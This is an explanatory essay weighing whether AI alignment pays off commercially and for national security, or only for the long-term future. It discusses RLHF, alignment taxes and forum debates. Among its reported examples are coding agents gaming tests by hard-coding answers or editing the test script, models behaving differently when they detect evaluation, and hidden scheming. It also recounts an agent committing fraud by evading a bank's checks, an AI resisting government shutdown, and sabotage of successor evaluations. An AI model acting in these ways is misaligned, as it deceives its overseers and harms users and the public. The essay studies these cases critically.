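# Does AI alignment matter for profit and national security, or only for the long-term future?

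## What alignment is, and who might pay for it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers or operators want. This is different from making the systems capable, since a system can understand an instruction and still pursue something else. Companies, universities and government institutes all work on alignment, but people disagree about how much of that work pays for itself. Some think that ordinary commercial pressure already produces the alignment customers want, and that the rest matters mainly for people in the distant future. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "alignment" means, because the word covers several things that different people would pay for.

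### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, later worked as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, offers a useful, narrow definition of alignment. In 2018 he wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or buy apples for a boss who prefers oranges, and still be aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the boss wanted. Learning more about the boss's tastes would make the assistant better at the job without making the assistant more aligned.

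Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite what it means for a computer program to "try". He thinks it is a mistake to settle this by assuming that a system tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what they are trying to achieve.

Others use the word more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers and more than 100 contributors, gives a common definition that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. It acknowledges that current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists don't know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

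Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers use "alignment" for three different ideals. Some call a system aligned when it does its tasks reliably. OpenAI used the word this way in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, when it criticized outputs that were "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user". Others mean that a system doesn't make society's problems worse, and a third group means that a very capable system won't pursue its own goals and escape human control. Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict. A model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent, which a researcher who fears a takeover may not welcome without countermeasures. Jha and colleagues leave it to others to measure how often such conflicts matter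 in practice. The distinction still affects who might pay for alignment, because customers clearly pay for reliability but are not yet billed for preventing a takeover.

### One bug, two ways to pass the tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software on its own) to fix a bug that makes a set of automated tests fail. When the agent finishes, every test passes. It may have fixed the bug, or it may have changed the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. Someone who looks only at the test results can't tell which it did.

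Agents do take this kind of shortcut. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script, which the agents could edit. To detect cheating, the researchers held back some test cases, had language models judge the solutions, and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. On 145 clearly stated problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers straight into its code once and Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI altered the testing script once, though its solution was correct. On nine more problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, the three agents hard-coded answers four, three and two times. The exact rates don't mean much now, because nine problems is a tiny sample and the agents ran on 2025 models. But the increase on the faulty problems may still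 matter, since real software projects have plenty of bad tests.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. *SpecBench* (2026) explains that it happens because, when the only feedback is whether the tests pass, the easiest approach is to pass them by any means.

A system is *behaviourally aligned* if it acts as wanted wherever people can observe and check it. The agent that altered the tests fails this standard as soon as somebody reads the list of changed files. Suppose the company starts reading the list and trains the agent not to touch the tests, and the tampering stops. The agent may now aim at working software, and so fix bugs properly even in parts of the program that nobody reviews. That would be *motivational alignment*, in which the system's own aims match what people want from it, so it acts well when unobserved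 and in new situations. Or the agent may still aim at passing the tests, and have learned only that edits to the test files get caught. That would be *hidden misalignment*, in which a system behaves well under observation while its aims differ from those of its developers.

More testing is of limited help because some systems can tell when they are being tested. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

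Training has a similar blind spot. A basic technique for making a language model behave is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent. People read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would like. Developers then repeatedly adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. But it pushes a model towards what raters approve of, which can include flattery, and raters can score only what they see. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training on scored behaviour, including RLHF and its descendants, cannot distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when someone might notice. They take no position on which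 of the two such training tends to produce.

### What alignment leaves out

If a fraudster asks an AI for phishing emails and gets them, the AI has done what its user wanted, so preventing this is a problem of misuse rather than alignment. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report also separates malicious use from malfunctions. The distinction blurs in practice because developers usually want their models to refuse the fraudster, and a model that refuses is aligned with its developer against its user.

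Securing a model's weights is a separate problem from alignment. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Alignment doesn't prevent the copying, and a thief would presumably prefer an obedient model to a disobedient one. But security does affect a worried developer's options. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed deployment for safety, there would be a good chance of the system leaking or being stolen in the meantime.

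Christiano defines alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing by its operator, and leaves open which thing is right. Alignment therefore doesn't give an AI good moral values, and a dictator could want aligned AI as much as a hospital does. The *Singapore Consensus* treats people's disagreement about how AI ought to behave as a separate and "fundamentally unsolvable" problem, which voting and similar procedures can at best manage.

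The concept closest to alignment is control, meaning the ability to monitor a system and stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, because enough safety measures might hold a misaligned system in check. People disagree about whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system, but for an ordinary coding agent they often are. The company in the example could lock the test files, which costs almost nothing and doesn't change the agent's aims. Anyone selling motivational alignment therefore has to compete with cheap measures like this one.

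### The possible buyers

A customer such as the company with the bug wants working software, and would pay more for an agent that reliably delivers it if the company could tell that agent from a less reliable one. The *Singapore Consensus* calls doubts about the reliability and security of agents leading bottlenecks to their adoption, so such demand clearly exists. Investors buy a share of the revenue and would like some protection against an accident that wipes it out.

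AI companies also use their own products, and increasingly have AI agents do AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a misaligned agent in charge of research might sabotage the evaluations of its successor. The company would then put the successor to work without knowing it was flawed, and each generation would be more capable than the last. A company has selfish reasons to want to avoid this, whatever it thinks about the far future.

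States want AI systems that carry out orders, and they want to keep the power to give those orders. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in which Christiano described an AI system resisting a government's attempt to shut it down. The system could recruit human allies and create enough confusion that ordinary people could not tell whether the AI, the company or the government was responsible. An official who cares only about the state's authority would pay something to avoid that.

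People alive today would be paying for their own safety, because the risk estimates below concern the next few years. On joining OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If it happened, he wrote, "most people could die". By November he was telling Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano says the September figures are not based on a model, and plenty of people reject the whole idea. Jha and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 called such fears "ridiculously overblown".

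The last group, *longtermists*, considers effects on the far future, including effects on people not yet born, a key moral priority. A longtermist would pay for alignment to improve the chance that later generations exist and live well. Because those generations could include so many people, even a small improvement may seem well worth the money.

Most of these beneficiaries are not party to any sale, and people not yet born can't pay at all. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. The usual example is factory smoke, which harms neighbours who have no part in the deal between the factory and its customers. When a coding agent alters the tests, the harm falls mostly on the customer, who can complain or switch supplier. But everybody is harmed if a system escapes human control, and the developer's profit calculation includes only the small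 share of that loss that falls on its owners.

Companies sometimes cooperate despite externalities. The *Singapore Consensus* points to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards, and suggests that AI developers could do the same where safety research offers little competitive edge. A company can safely share research that gives it little edge, but it also has little reason to pay for that research on its own.

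### Christiano's worry and Casper's reply

In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano published a post explaining that he worked on alignment mainly because, without it, AI systems were reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10–20%. He added that existing systems were misaligned too. ChatGPT, for example, made up facts and often defended them when a user challenged it. Failures like these gave researchers something to practise on.

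Companies were using alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and Christiano worried that people who found those products irritating might come to think this was what alignment meant. They could then turn against all alignment work, including the part that might prevent a catastrophe. Alignment in Christiano's sense doesn't dictate how a product should behave, so one developer could build a model that writes sexual material and another could build one that won't. The comments under the post suggest he had a point. One reader complained that "alignment" had turned into making AI express the correct politics, and wondered whether anyone still cared about the risk of extinction.

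Casper, then at MIT, described *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* as "a reply but not an objection" to Christiano. He accepted Christiano's worry about backlash but denied that work on catastrophic risk is separate from work on present-day applications. He argued that lesser harms matter in their own right, and that work on them also helps with catastrophic risk. Making self-driving cars safe would require techniques for robustness and anomaly detection that researchers could build on when the stakes are higher, and laws against discriminatory AI would set precedents for restraining dangerous AI. Casper also saw the people working on such problems as natural allies, and thought dismissing them was a much bigger source of backlash than the one Christiano feared.

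Christiano agreed with most of this and gave an example from his own research on detecting anomalies in how a model arrives at its output. He was mainly concerned that a model might report what a human would say instead of what is true, or that it might recognise an evaluation and behave differently once it believed it was free to act. He thought neither was a serious problem for self-driving cars, because their makers can check the relevant facts directly and have far more pressing things to fix. Anyone who mistook his research for car safety work would judge it by the wrong standard, and he thought it somewhat dishonest to win support through that confusion. He allowed that other work, such as training models against deliberately hostile inputs, could more plausibly serve both purposes.

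Casper wasn't persuaded. He replied that any misaligned model has a bug, some set of inputs that makes it do bad things, and that he struggled to think of a tool that would find the insidious bugs and miss the ordinary ones. He is probably right that good tools would find both, but somebody has to pay to develop them first. A carmaker might gladly borrow a technique for catching models that behave well only under evaluation, but it is much harder to imagine the carmaker commissioning one.

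## The argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future

A carmaker has a reason not to commission research on models that behave well only under evaluation, because its customers would never see the difference. If the same reasoning applies to every company and government, research on models' hidden aims seems to have no commercial or military value. The full argument has four premises.

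1. Firms and states pay for results that they can observe within their own planning horizon.
2. Over that horizon, a system with hidden misalignment can deliver the same results as a system whose aims match its developer's.
3. So alignment beyond good observable behaviour adds nothing to profit or national security.
4. That extra alignment does change who or what shapes the long-term future.

If all this is right, the value of the extra alignment is moral, and industry will underinvest in it.

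Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Parts of it appear in forum posts and comments, often from people who would reject the rest. For example, the commenter who best explains why customers might not punish a disobedient AI also expects such AIs to gather power until they no longer need us, and that worry isn't only about the distant future.

### What firms and states pay for

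*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a simplified model of what AI companies pay for. In the model, companies fund safety research because it improves their brand and prevents harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation. They keep spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on making the AI more capable. Customers, courts and regulators can react only to what they find out about, so a company that follows this rule is mostly paying for visible results.

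Steady spending on research whose success no outsider could notice would count against this picture, especially if the spending survived a bad year. The same post considers it plausible that some companies spend some money on preventing an existential catastrophe for its own sake. But spending alone wouldn't show that this is their motive, because companies can have other reasons to fund the research. One contributor to the discussion of *AI safety has 12 months left* suggests that AI companies may do safety research only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. In that case the companies would still be paying for something they can observe, staff who don't quit. But the research would then add to profit even if it never made a system safer, which is a problem for the claim that it adds nothing. Companies would also have a reason to fund whatever research reassures their staff,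 which may not be the research that makes systems safer.

The argument depends a lot on how long the planning horizon is. Investors in AI companies are paying largely for agents that they hope will work with little supervision some years from now, and governments order weapons that they expect to use for decades. A longer horizon makes it easier to believe that firms and states pay only for what falls inside it. But it also gives hidden faults more time to appear, which makes it harder to believe that a misaligned system will deliver the same results as an aligned one throughout. Anyone defending the argument has to use the same horizon for both premises.

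### Disobedience that nobody notices

When Anthropic's Claude 4 models were new, Tyre described in *Eli's shortform feed* the future that felt most realistic to him, though he stressed that this was not his considered position. In this future, developers mostly succeed in aligning AI agents as able as a human genius by using "behavioral alignment patches". When training produces a new form of reward hacking, they add examples and counterexamples of it to the training, and the problem becomes manageable.

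A commenter, quanticle, objected that such agents might merely seem safe. Tyre replied that disobedience would greatly reduce an agent's commercial value, so market pressure would either solve the problem or lead companies to try very hard and "legibly fail". *Machines of Faithful Obedience* similarly predicts that, for commercial and cultural reasons, most of the computing power used to run AI will go to obedient AIs in the first years or decades after AI reaches human level.

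In response, quanticle pointed out that disobedience lowers a product's value only if somebody detects it and it soon costs the user money. Otherwise nobody penalises it, and customers may even reward it. Suppose an AI agent works out how a bank's fraud detection software operates and uses this to commit fraud on its user's behalf. The user never asked for this, sees only that every payment goes through smoothly, and is delighted, at least in the short run. Meanwhile, the AI has learned what the financial system fails to detect, and could later exploit this for its own purposes.

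In this example, the user doesn't know what the agent is doing and isn't the one losing money. Some users who did find out would presumably keep quiet, so better detection by customers would not be enough. The bank would have to notice the fraud, trace it back to the agent, and make somebody pay. The agent's growing knowledge of loopholes also causes no losses until the agent uses it, which might be years after the sale.

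Quanticle also expected checking to get harder. The models of the time learned almost nothing after release, so developers could test a model that would barely change. If an agent keeps learning from its work, a test on the day of release is a poor guide to what it will do a year later.

This thought experiment shows only that hidden disobedience could be profitable, not that it is common. A bank that uncovered the fraud would probably sue, and the AI company would then notice the problem very quickly. Still, the distinction between faults that customers see and faults they miss seems right. In the same thread, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expected "customer visible" cheating to decline in the short run but thought it quite possible that a more capable model would bring more malignant misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* links the faults of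 recent models partly to work that is hard to check.

Several kinds of evidence could show that hidden misalignment does affect results. Researchers might find that a system with its own aims does worse at everyday work, so customers leave without learning why. Or developers might learn to find hidden aims before they do any harm, by training simple detectors on a model's internal activity or by having a second model read its written reasoning.

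Hidden misalignment might also be rare. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next* argues that AIs already mostly try to do what people intend, and that they have stayed "really nice and somewhat naive" as developers trained them increasingly hard. If that is correct, the long-term-only argument is about a kind of system that companies seldom build. However, a system that had learned to hide its aims would also seem nice. Evidence from inside the model would be much more convincing, but getting it takes research that, according to the long-term-only argument, no company has a reason to fund.

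### What a prevented failure is worth to a company

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a company is considering a research project that would make its AI fail less often. The company's return is:

**tasks × fall in failure rate × chance that someone traces a failure to the AI × cost to the company per traced failure − cost of the research**

In a hypothetical example, the AI performs 1,000,000 tasks. The research costs $100,000 and would lower the failure rate by one percentage point, preventing 10,000 failures. Each failure that somebody traces to the AI costs the company $50 in refunds and lost business.

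| Chance of tracing a failure | Failures prevented | Of these, traceable | Return before research cost | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 | $10,000 | −$90,000 |

The company funds the project if the chance of tracing a failure is 80% but not if it is 2%, even though the project prevents equally many failures. If each failure also costs the customer $50, whether or not anyone traces it, then customers lose $500,000 in either case if the company does nothing. The project would save them five times what it costs, but with a 2% chance of tracing, the company would pay at most $10,000 for it, a tenth of its price.

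Delay has a similar effect to poor detection. Suppose customers trace 80% of the failures, but only after ten years, and the company discounts future money at 20% a year, dividing by 1.2 for each year of waiting. The $400,000 is then worth about $65,000 today, so the company turns the project down.

Averages can also understate a company's reason to prevent failures. Suppose one of the 10,000 failures would be a disaster costing the company $10 million if anyone traced it. Avoiding a 2% chance of that loss is worth $200,000, twice the price of the research. So a company may have good reason to care about rare, hidden failures if some of them are bad enough, at least up to the point where the damage would bankrupt it and further losses would fall on other people.

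The arithmetic also suggests that a company may not want its customers to get better at tracing failures. If the company skips the research and the 10,000 failures happen, they cost it $10,000 when each has a 2% chance of being traced. A public tool that raised the chance to 80% would raise the cost to $400,000. The company might still build the tool for its own use, to catch faults before release, or publish it to embarrass a less careful rival.

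A positive return isn't always enough for a company to fund safety research, either. By the reasoning in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the company compares that research with everything else it could do with the money. The project with 80% tracing brings in four dollars for each dollar spent, but a company that could get five from capabilities research, and couldn't afford both, wouldn't fund it.

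Finally, the chance that a failure is traced, and what it costs if it is, can change. The same post argues that companies' commercial reasons to invest in safety grew much stronger after the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an AI hacked a company. It compares safety effort to a thermostat. Warning signs make people more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. The warning signs then become rarer, and awareness and effort fall again. But effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the problems people can see, which could be far too low if AIs are scheming to seem nice.

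### Two meanings of alignment in one dispute

People who disagree about whether alignment is profitable are often talking about different research. In one LessWrong thread, somebody asked whether safety research would be among the first things AI companies cut if venture capital became scarce, and compared it to tobacco companies funding cancer research. Another commenter replied that tobacco companies would want to make cigarettes harmless if they could, because fewer smokers would quit, but that a company running out of money would think about survival first.

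A third view was that alignment is already commercially useful. Customers want an AI that understands and follows their instructions, and no company wants its product to leak personal information or hard-code expected test results. On this view, alignment is probably the biggest bottleneck in selling agents that use software tools.

The person worried about funding only partly accepted this. They doubted that preventing *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate, would make a product more profitable. They had the same doubt about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A company could instead spend the money on making its model more engaging, more capable or cheaper to run.

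Both sides can be right, because they can mean different things by "alignment". Leaked data and faked test results are failures of behavioural alignment, and customers get angry when they discover them. Research on scheming is about motivational alignment, and customers don't get angry about successful scheming because they don't notice it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* warns against treating terms such as "alignment", "safety" and "capabilities" as interchangeable, and this thread shows how doing so can cause confusion.

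The disagreement was also partly about substance. The defender of alignment's commercial value replied that the big money is in selling agents to businesses, which don't care how engaging an agent is but do care whether it is aligned, including whether it schemes. A breakthrough in performance would usually be worth more than one in alignment, but so many people have already worked on performance that spending on alignment may bring a better return. This would apply especially to companies that can't afford the largest training runs and have to compete on something else.

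Businesses would surely pay to avoid a scheming AI if they could recognise one, but the thread leaves open whether they can. A business that catches its AI purchasing agent favouring one supplier for reasons of its own will cancel the contract. But if the agent's choices always look defensible, the business will renew, so a developer that prevents scheming earns nothing extra for it.

### No private value, or too little

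The claim that extra alignment adds nothing to profit or security has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, no company or state gains anything from extra alignment. In the weak version, companies and states gain something, but less than society as a whole does, so they invest too little in it.

The strong version is very hard to defend. In the invented example, even a 2% chance of tracing a failure made the research worth $10,000 to the company, which would have bought it for $5,000. The value falls to zero only if nobody ever traces a failure or if traced failures cost the company nothing. A company also doesn't know in advance whether its system has hidden aims. A misaligned system can deliver the same results as an aligned one for years, but it might not, and people routinely pay to insure against unlikely events.

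The arithmetic also leaves out losses that a company doesn't trace. If an AI company's own research agents quietly do bad work, the company's progress slows even if no one discovers why. Preventing this is valuable to the company, but managers who can't see the loss may never budget for it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* goes further and rejects the idea that alignment research makes companies less competitive. One clear case of research on hidden aims that earned a company more than it cost would refute the strong version of the argument.

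None of this refutes the weak version of the argument, because a company can gain from research and still leave most of the benefit to others. In the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one participant compares interpretability to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the best machine learning researchers love. The participant is confident that the book has helped, though it is hard to name a concrete advance that came from it. People often have too little incentive to produce things with large but diffuse benefits. If interpretability is like this, funding it may be unprofitable for each company that considers it, even though it would be profitable for the industry as a whole.

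To refute the weak version, someone would have to show that companies already fund research on hidden aims about as much as everyone affected would want. That is hard to measure because the right amount depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which people disagree about enormously. But the weak version gives a reason only to expect underinvestment, not to think that alignment's value is only moral.

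### From the company's horizon to the distant future

The remaining premise is that extra alignment changes who or what shapes the long-term future. It would be false if people could always discover and correct a system's hidden aims later, or if monitoring and shutdown could contain misaligned systems indefinitely. Even if the premise is true of alignment in general, it might not be true of current alignment research.

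One contributor to the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy* thinks that making AI serve people today is highly profitable and speeds up the industry, but that current methods don't seem to address superhuman agents that pursue their own goals. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* also expresses doubt that aligning current AIs will help much once AIs are able to take over the world. A longtermist who accepts this can't assume that whatever research the market neglects is good for the future, because some of it may be useless to everyone.

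Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a disaster could happen after a company's planning horizon but long before the distant future. Suppose a company plans five years ahead and a system with hidden aims seizes control in year ten. The company had no commercial reason to prevent this, and later generations lose their future. But most people alive today would still be alive in year ten, so they have selfish reasons to want it prevented.

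## Alignment work that improves the product

Some alignment work has produced commercial value well within a company's planning horizon. The obvious example is RLHF, which people worried about an AI catastrophe helped develop. Nearly every leading AI company now uses it, including some that show little interest in catastrophes. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still presents it as a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant. It is unclear whether RLHF is typical of alignment research, or whether its success predicts similar success for research on hidden aims.

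### Three alignment taxes

An *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who took over OpenAI's alignment team in 2021, describes three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A *performance tax* means that the aligned model does worse than an unaligned one at something customers want. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power needed to make up the difference. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, its running costs double, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the extra cost is 30%, because the company would have paid for the first attempt anyway. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since businesses that build on one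 company's model can easily switch to another's.

A *development tax* is the money and effort spent aligning a model, such as researchers' time, computing power and raters' wages. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so it should be a smaller burden for a company with a very large training budget than for a small competitor.

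The last kind is a *time-to-deployment tax*. Each day that a company spends aligning a finished model, it loses sales it could have made with the unaligned version. Alignment took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse code and data. But he warned that once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new methods, and the delay could grow again.

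All three taxes discourage alignment even without competition, because a monopolist also dislikes costs, delays and worse products. Competition matters less when a company uses AI for its own alignment research, because that AI doesn't have to win customers. In one of Leike's examples, alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget with no tax. A performance tax of 1,000% would raise this to 11%, which a company could still afford.

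Leike leaves the cost of finding a way to align AI of any capability out of a product's budget, because it would be a one-time expense and today's products don't require it. This is sensible accounting, but it also means that no particular product's budget has to cover the research.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. After joining OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing it with feedback from a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from people would be more compelling. Most machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He expected simple versions of the method to run into serious problems as AI became more capable, and he hoped that a working version would get people interested in fixing them.

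Researchers first used RLHF to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, moved on to summarising text, and then started applying the method to products.

The best evidence of how this affected customers is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text from the internet, so it tended to continue a prompt instead of following it. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

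To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. Across both sets, most of the prompts came from customers.

The largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

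Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This argument for alignment work doesn't depend on concern about human extinction.

Alignment training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3, at first, on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the alignment training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three.

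A company selling translations might have regretted the switch, but most customers wanted something else. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their use, while classification and question answering, which standard benchmarks mostly test, made up about 18%. So a model can score worse on benchmarks and still be a much better product.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to satisfy its contractors, who were not its customers. This is a limited problem, because a separate group of raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences. It matters more that customers were mainly getting a model that followed instructions, with only a small improvement in safety. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, about equally toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxicity. During training, the researchers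 had put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In January 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading fast, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until basic solutions work, and that more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. He also denied that RLHF had sped up AI much. He wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

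One commenter was baffled by this. They thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. They estimated that it had added around $10 billion of investment in AI.

Christiano called the figure totally unreasonable, but he and the commenter meant different things by AI investment. The commenter was counting $200–500 billion a year, including much of what the big technology companies spent internally, so $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AI as capable as people at most work would have come 1–4 weeks later, while the commenter's estimate was closer to 8–16 weeks.

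They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and were mostly reacting to a free, convenient chatbot. He thought a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. The InstructGPT results suggest he was underrating RLHF. About 73% of the time, raters preferred the finished model to one that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. But a model that people prefer in a side-by-side test won't necessarily attract many more users.

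The commenter's other evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Another user had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the commenter thought it behaved too badly to be economically viable. This is weak evidence, since the guess may be wrong and Microsoft may have trained Sydney poorly. A third person suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on its bad answers. That seems plausible and would explain how a small average improvement could be worth a lot of money.

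Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He pointed to John Schulman, who wanted to make useful things and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. The commenter replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was poor evidence of what a purely commercial team would have done. The commenter also claimed that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. That was wrong, because DeepMind had already used RLHF for its chatbot Sparrow, which Leike lists alongside ChatGPT. But Sparrow only modestly supports Christiano's argument, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's RLHF work on language models, had moved to DeepMind.

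If Christiano is right, companies will develop this kind of alignment without help from people worried about the long-term future. But if the commenter is right, a very profitable method went unused for years until such people took it up, and companies may underinvest even in alignment that would make them money because they don't know it would.

### Problems that raters miss

A different complaint is that RLHF hides failures. In a discussion of AI companies' incentives, one critic argued that RLHF teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so the model looks aligned whether or not it is. The critic's longer essay, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, concedes that somebody else would probably have invented the method.

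There is good evidence that raters can be fooled. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it only looked as if it was reaching the object. In another study the paper cites, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. The paper classes this as a fundamental limitation, which better RLHF could reduce but not remove.

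Christiano replied to such worries that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak raters whose mistakes better raters can catch. He also thought that companies without RLHF would hide the same problems with cruder methods. This is a good answer for researchers, but a customer gets only the finished model and can't compare it with a version whose faults are easier to see.

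### The case for a negative alignment tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, argues that some alignment methods, including RLHF, make a system more capable, so companies have to adopt them to stay competitive. It quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. AE Studio also cites OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both its answers and its resistance to misuse.

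A commenter objected that this credits all of RLHF with the benefits of one part. Raters reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless. If developers told raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become more capable, since users often complain about refusals. AE Studio replied that RLHF changes far more than a model's willingness to use rude words. It does, but most of the other changes affect helpfulness, so the commenter seems right that training for harmlessness alone could make a model less capable.

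Another commenter pointed out, and AE Studio accepted, that alignment research could make AI more useful on average and still leave safe, world-changing AI harder to build than the dangerous kind. This makes a negative alignment tax much less reassuring, because a company could adopt every profitable alignment method and still lack the one that prevents a catastrophe.

AE Studio took the commercial case further in *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 today, after decades of investment, and AE Studio expects aligned AI to become competitive in a similar way. It cites ten papers as support, and later used them again in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. The papers include methods for criticising a model's answers, checking its reasoning, balancing several goals in RLHF, and steering a model through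 its internal activity. In the first essay, AE Studio also asks governments to fund neglected alignment research, which is the work it does, so its examples deserve scrutiny.

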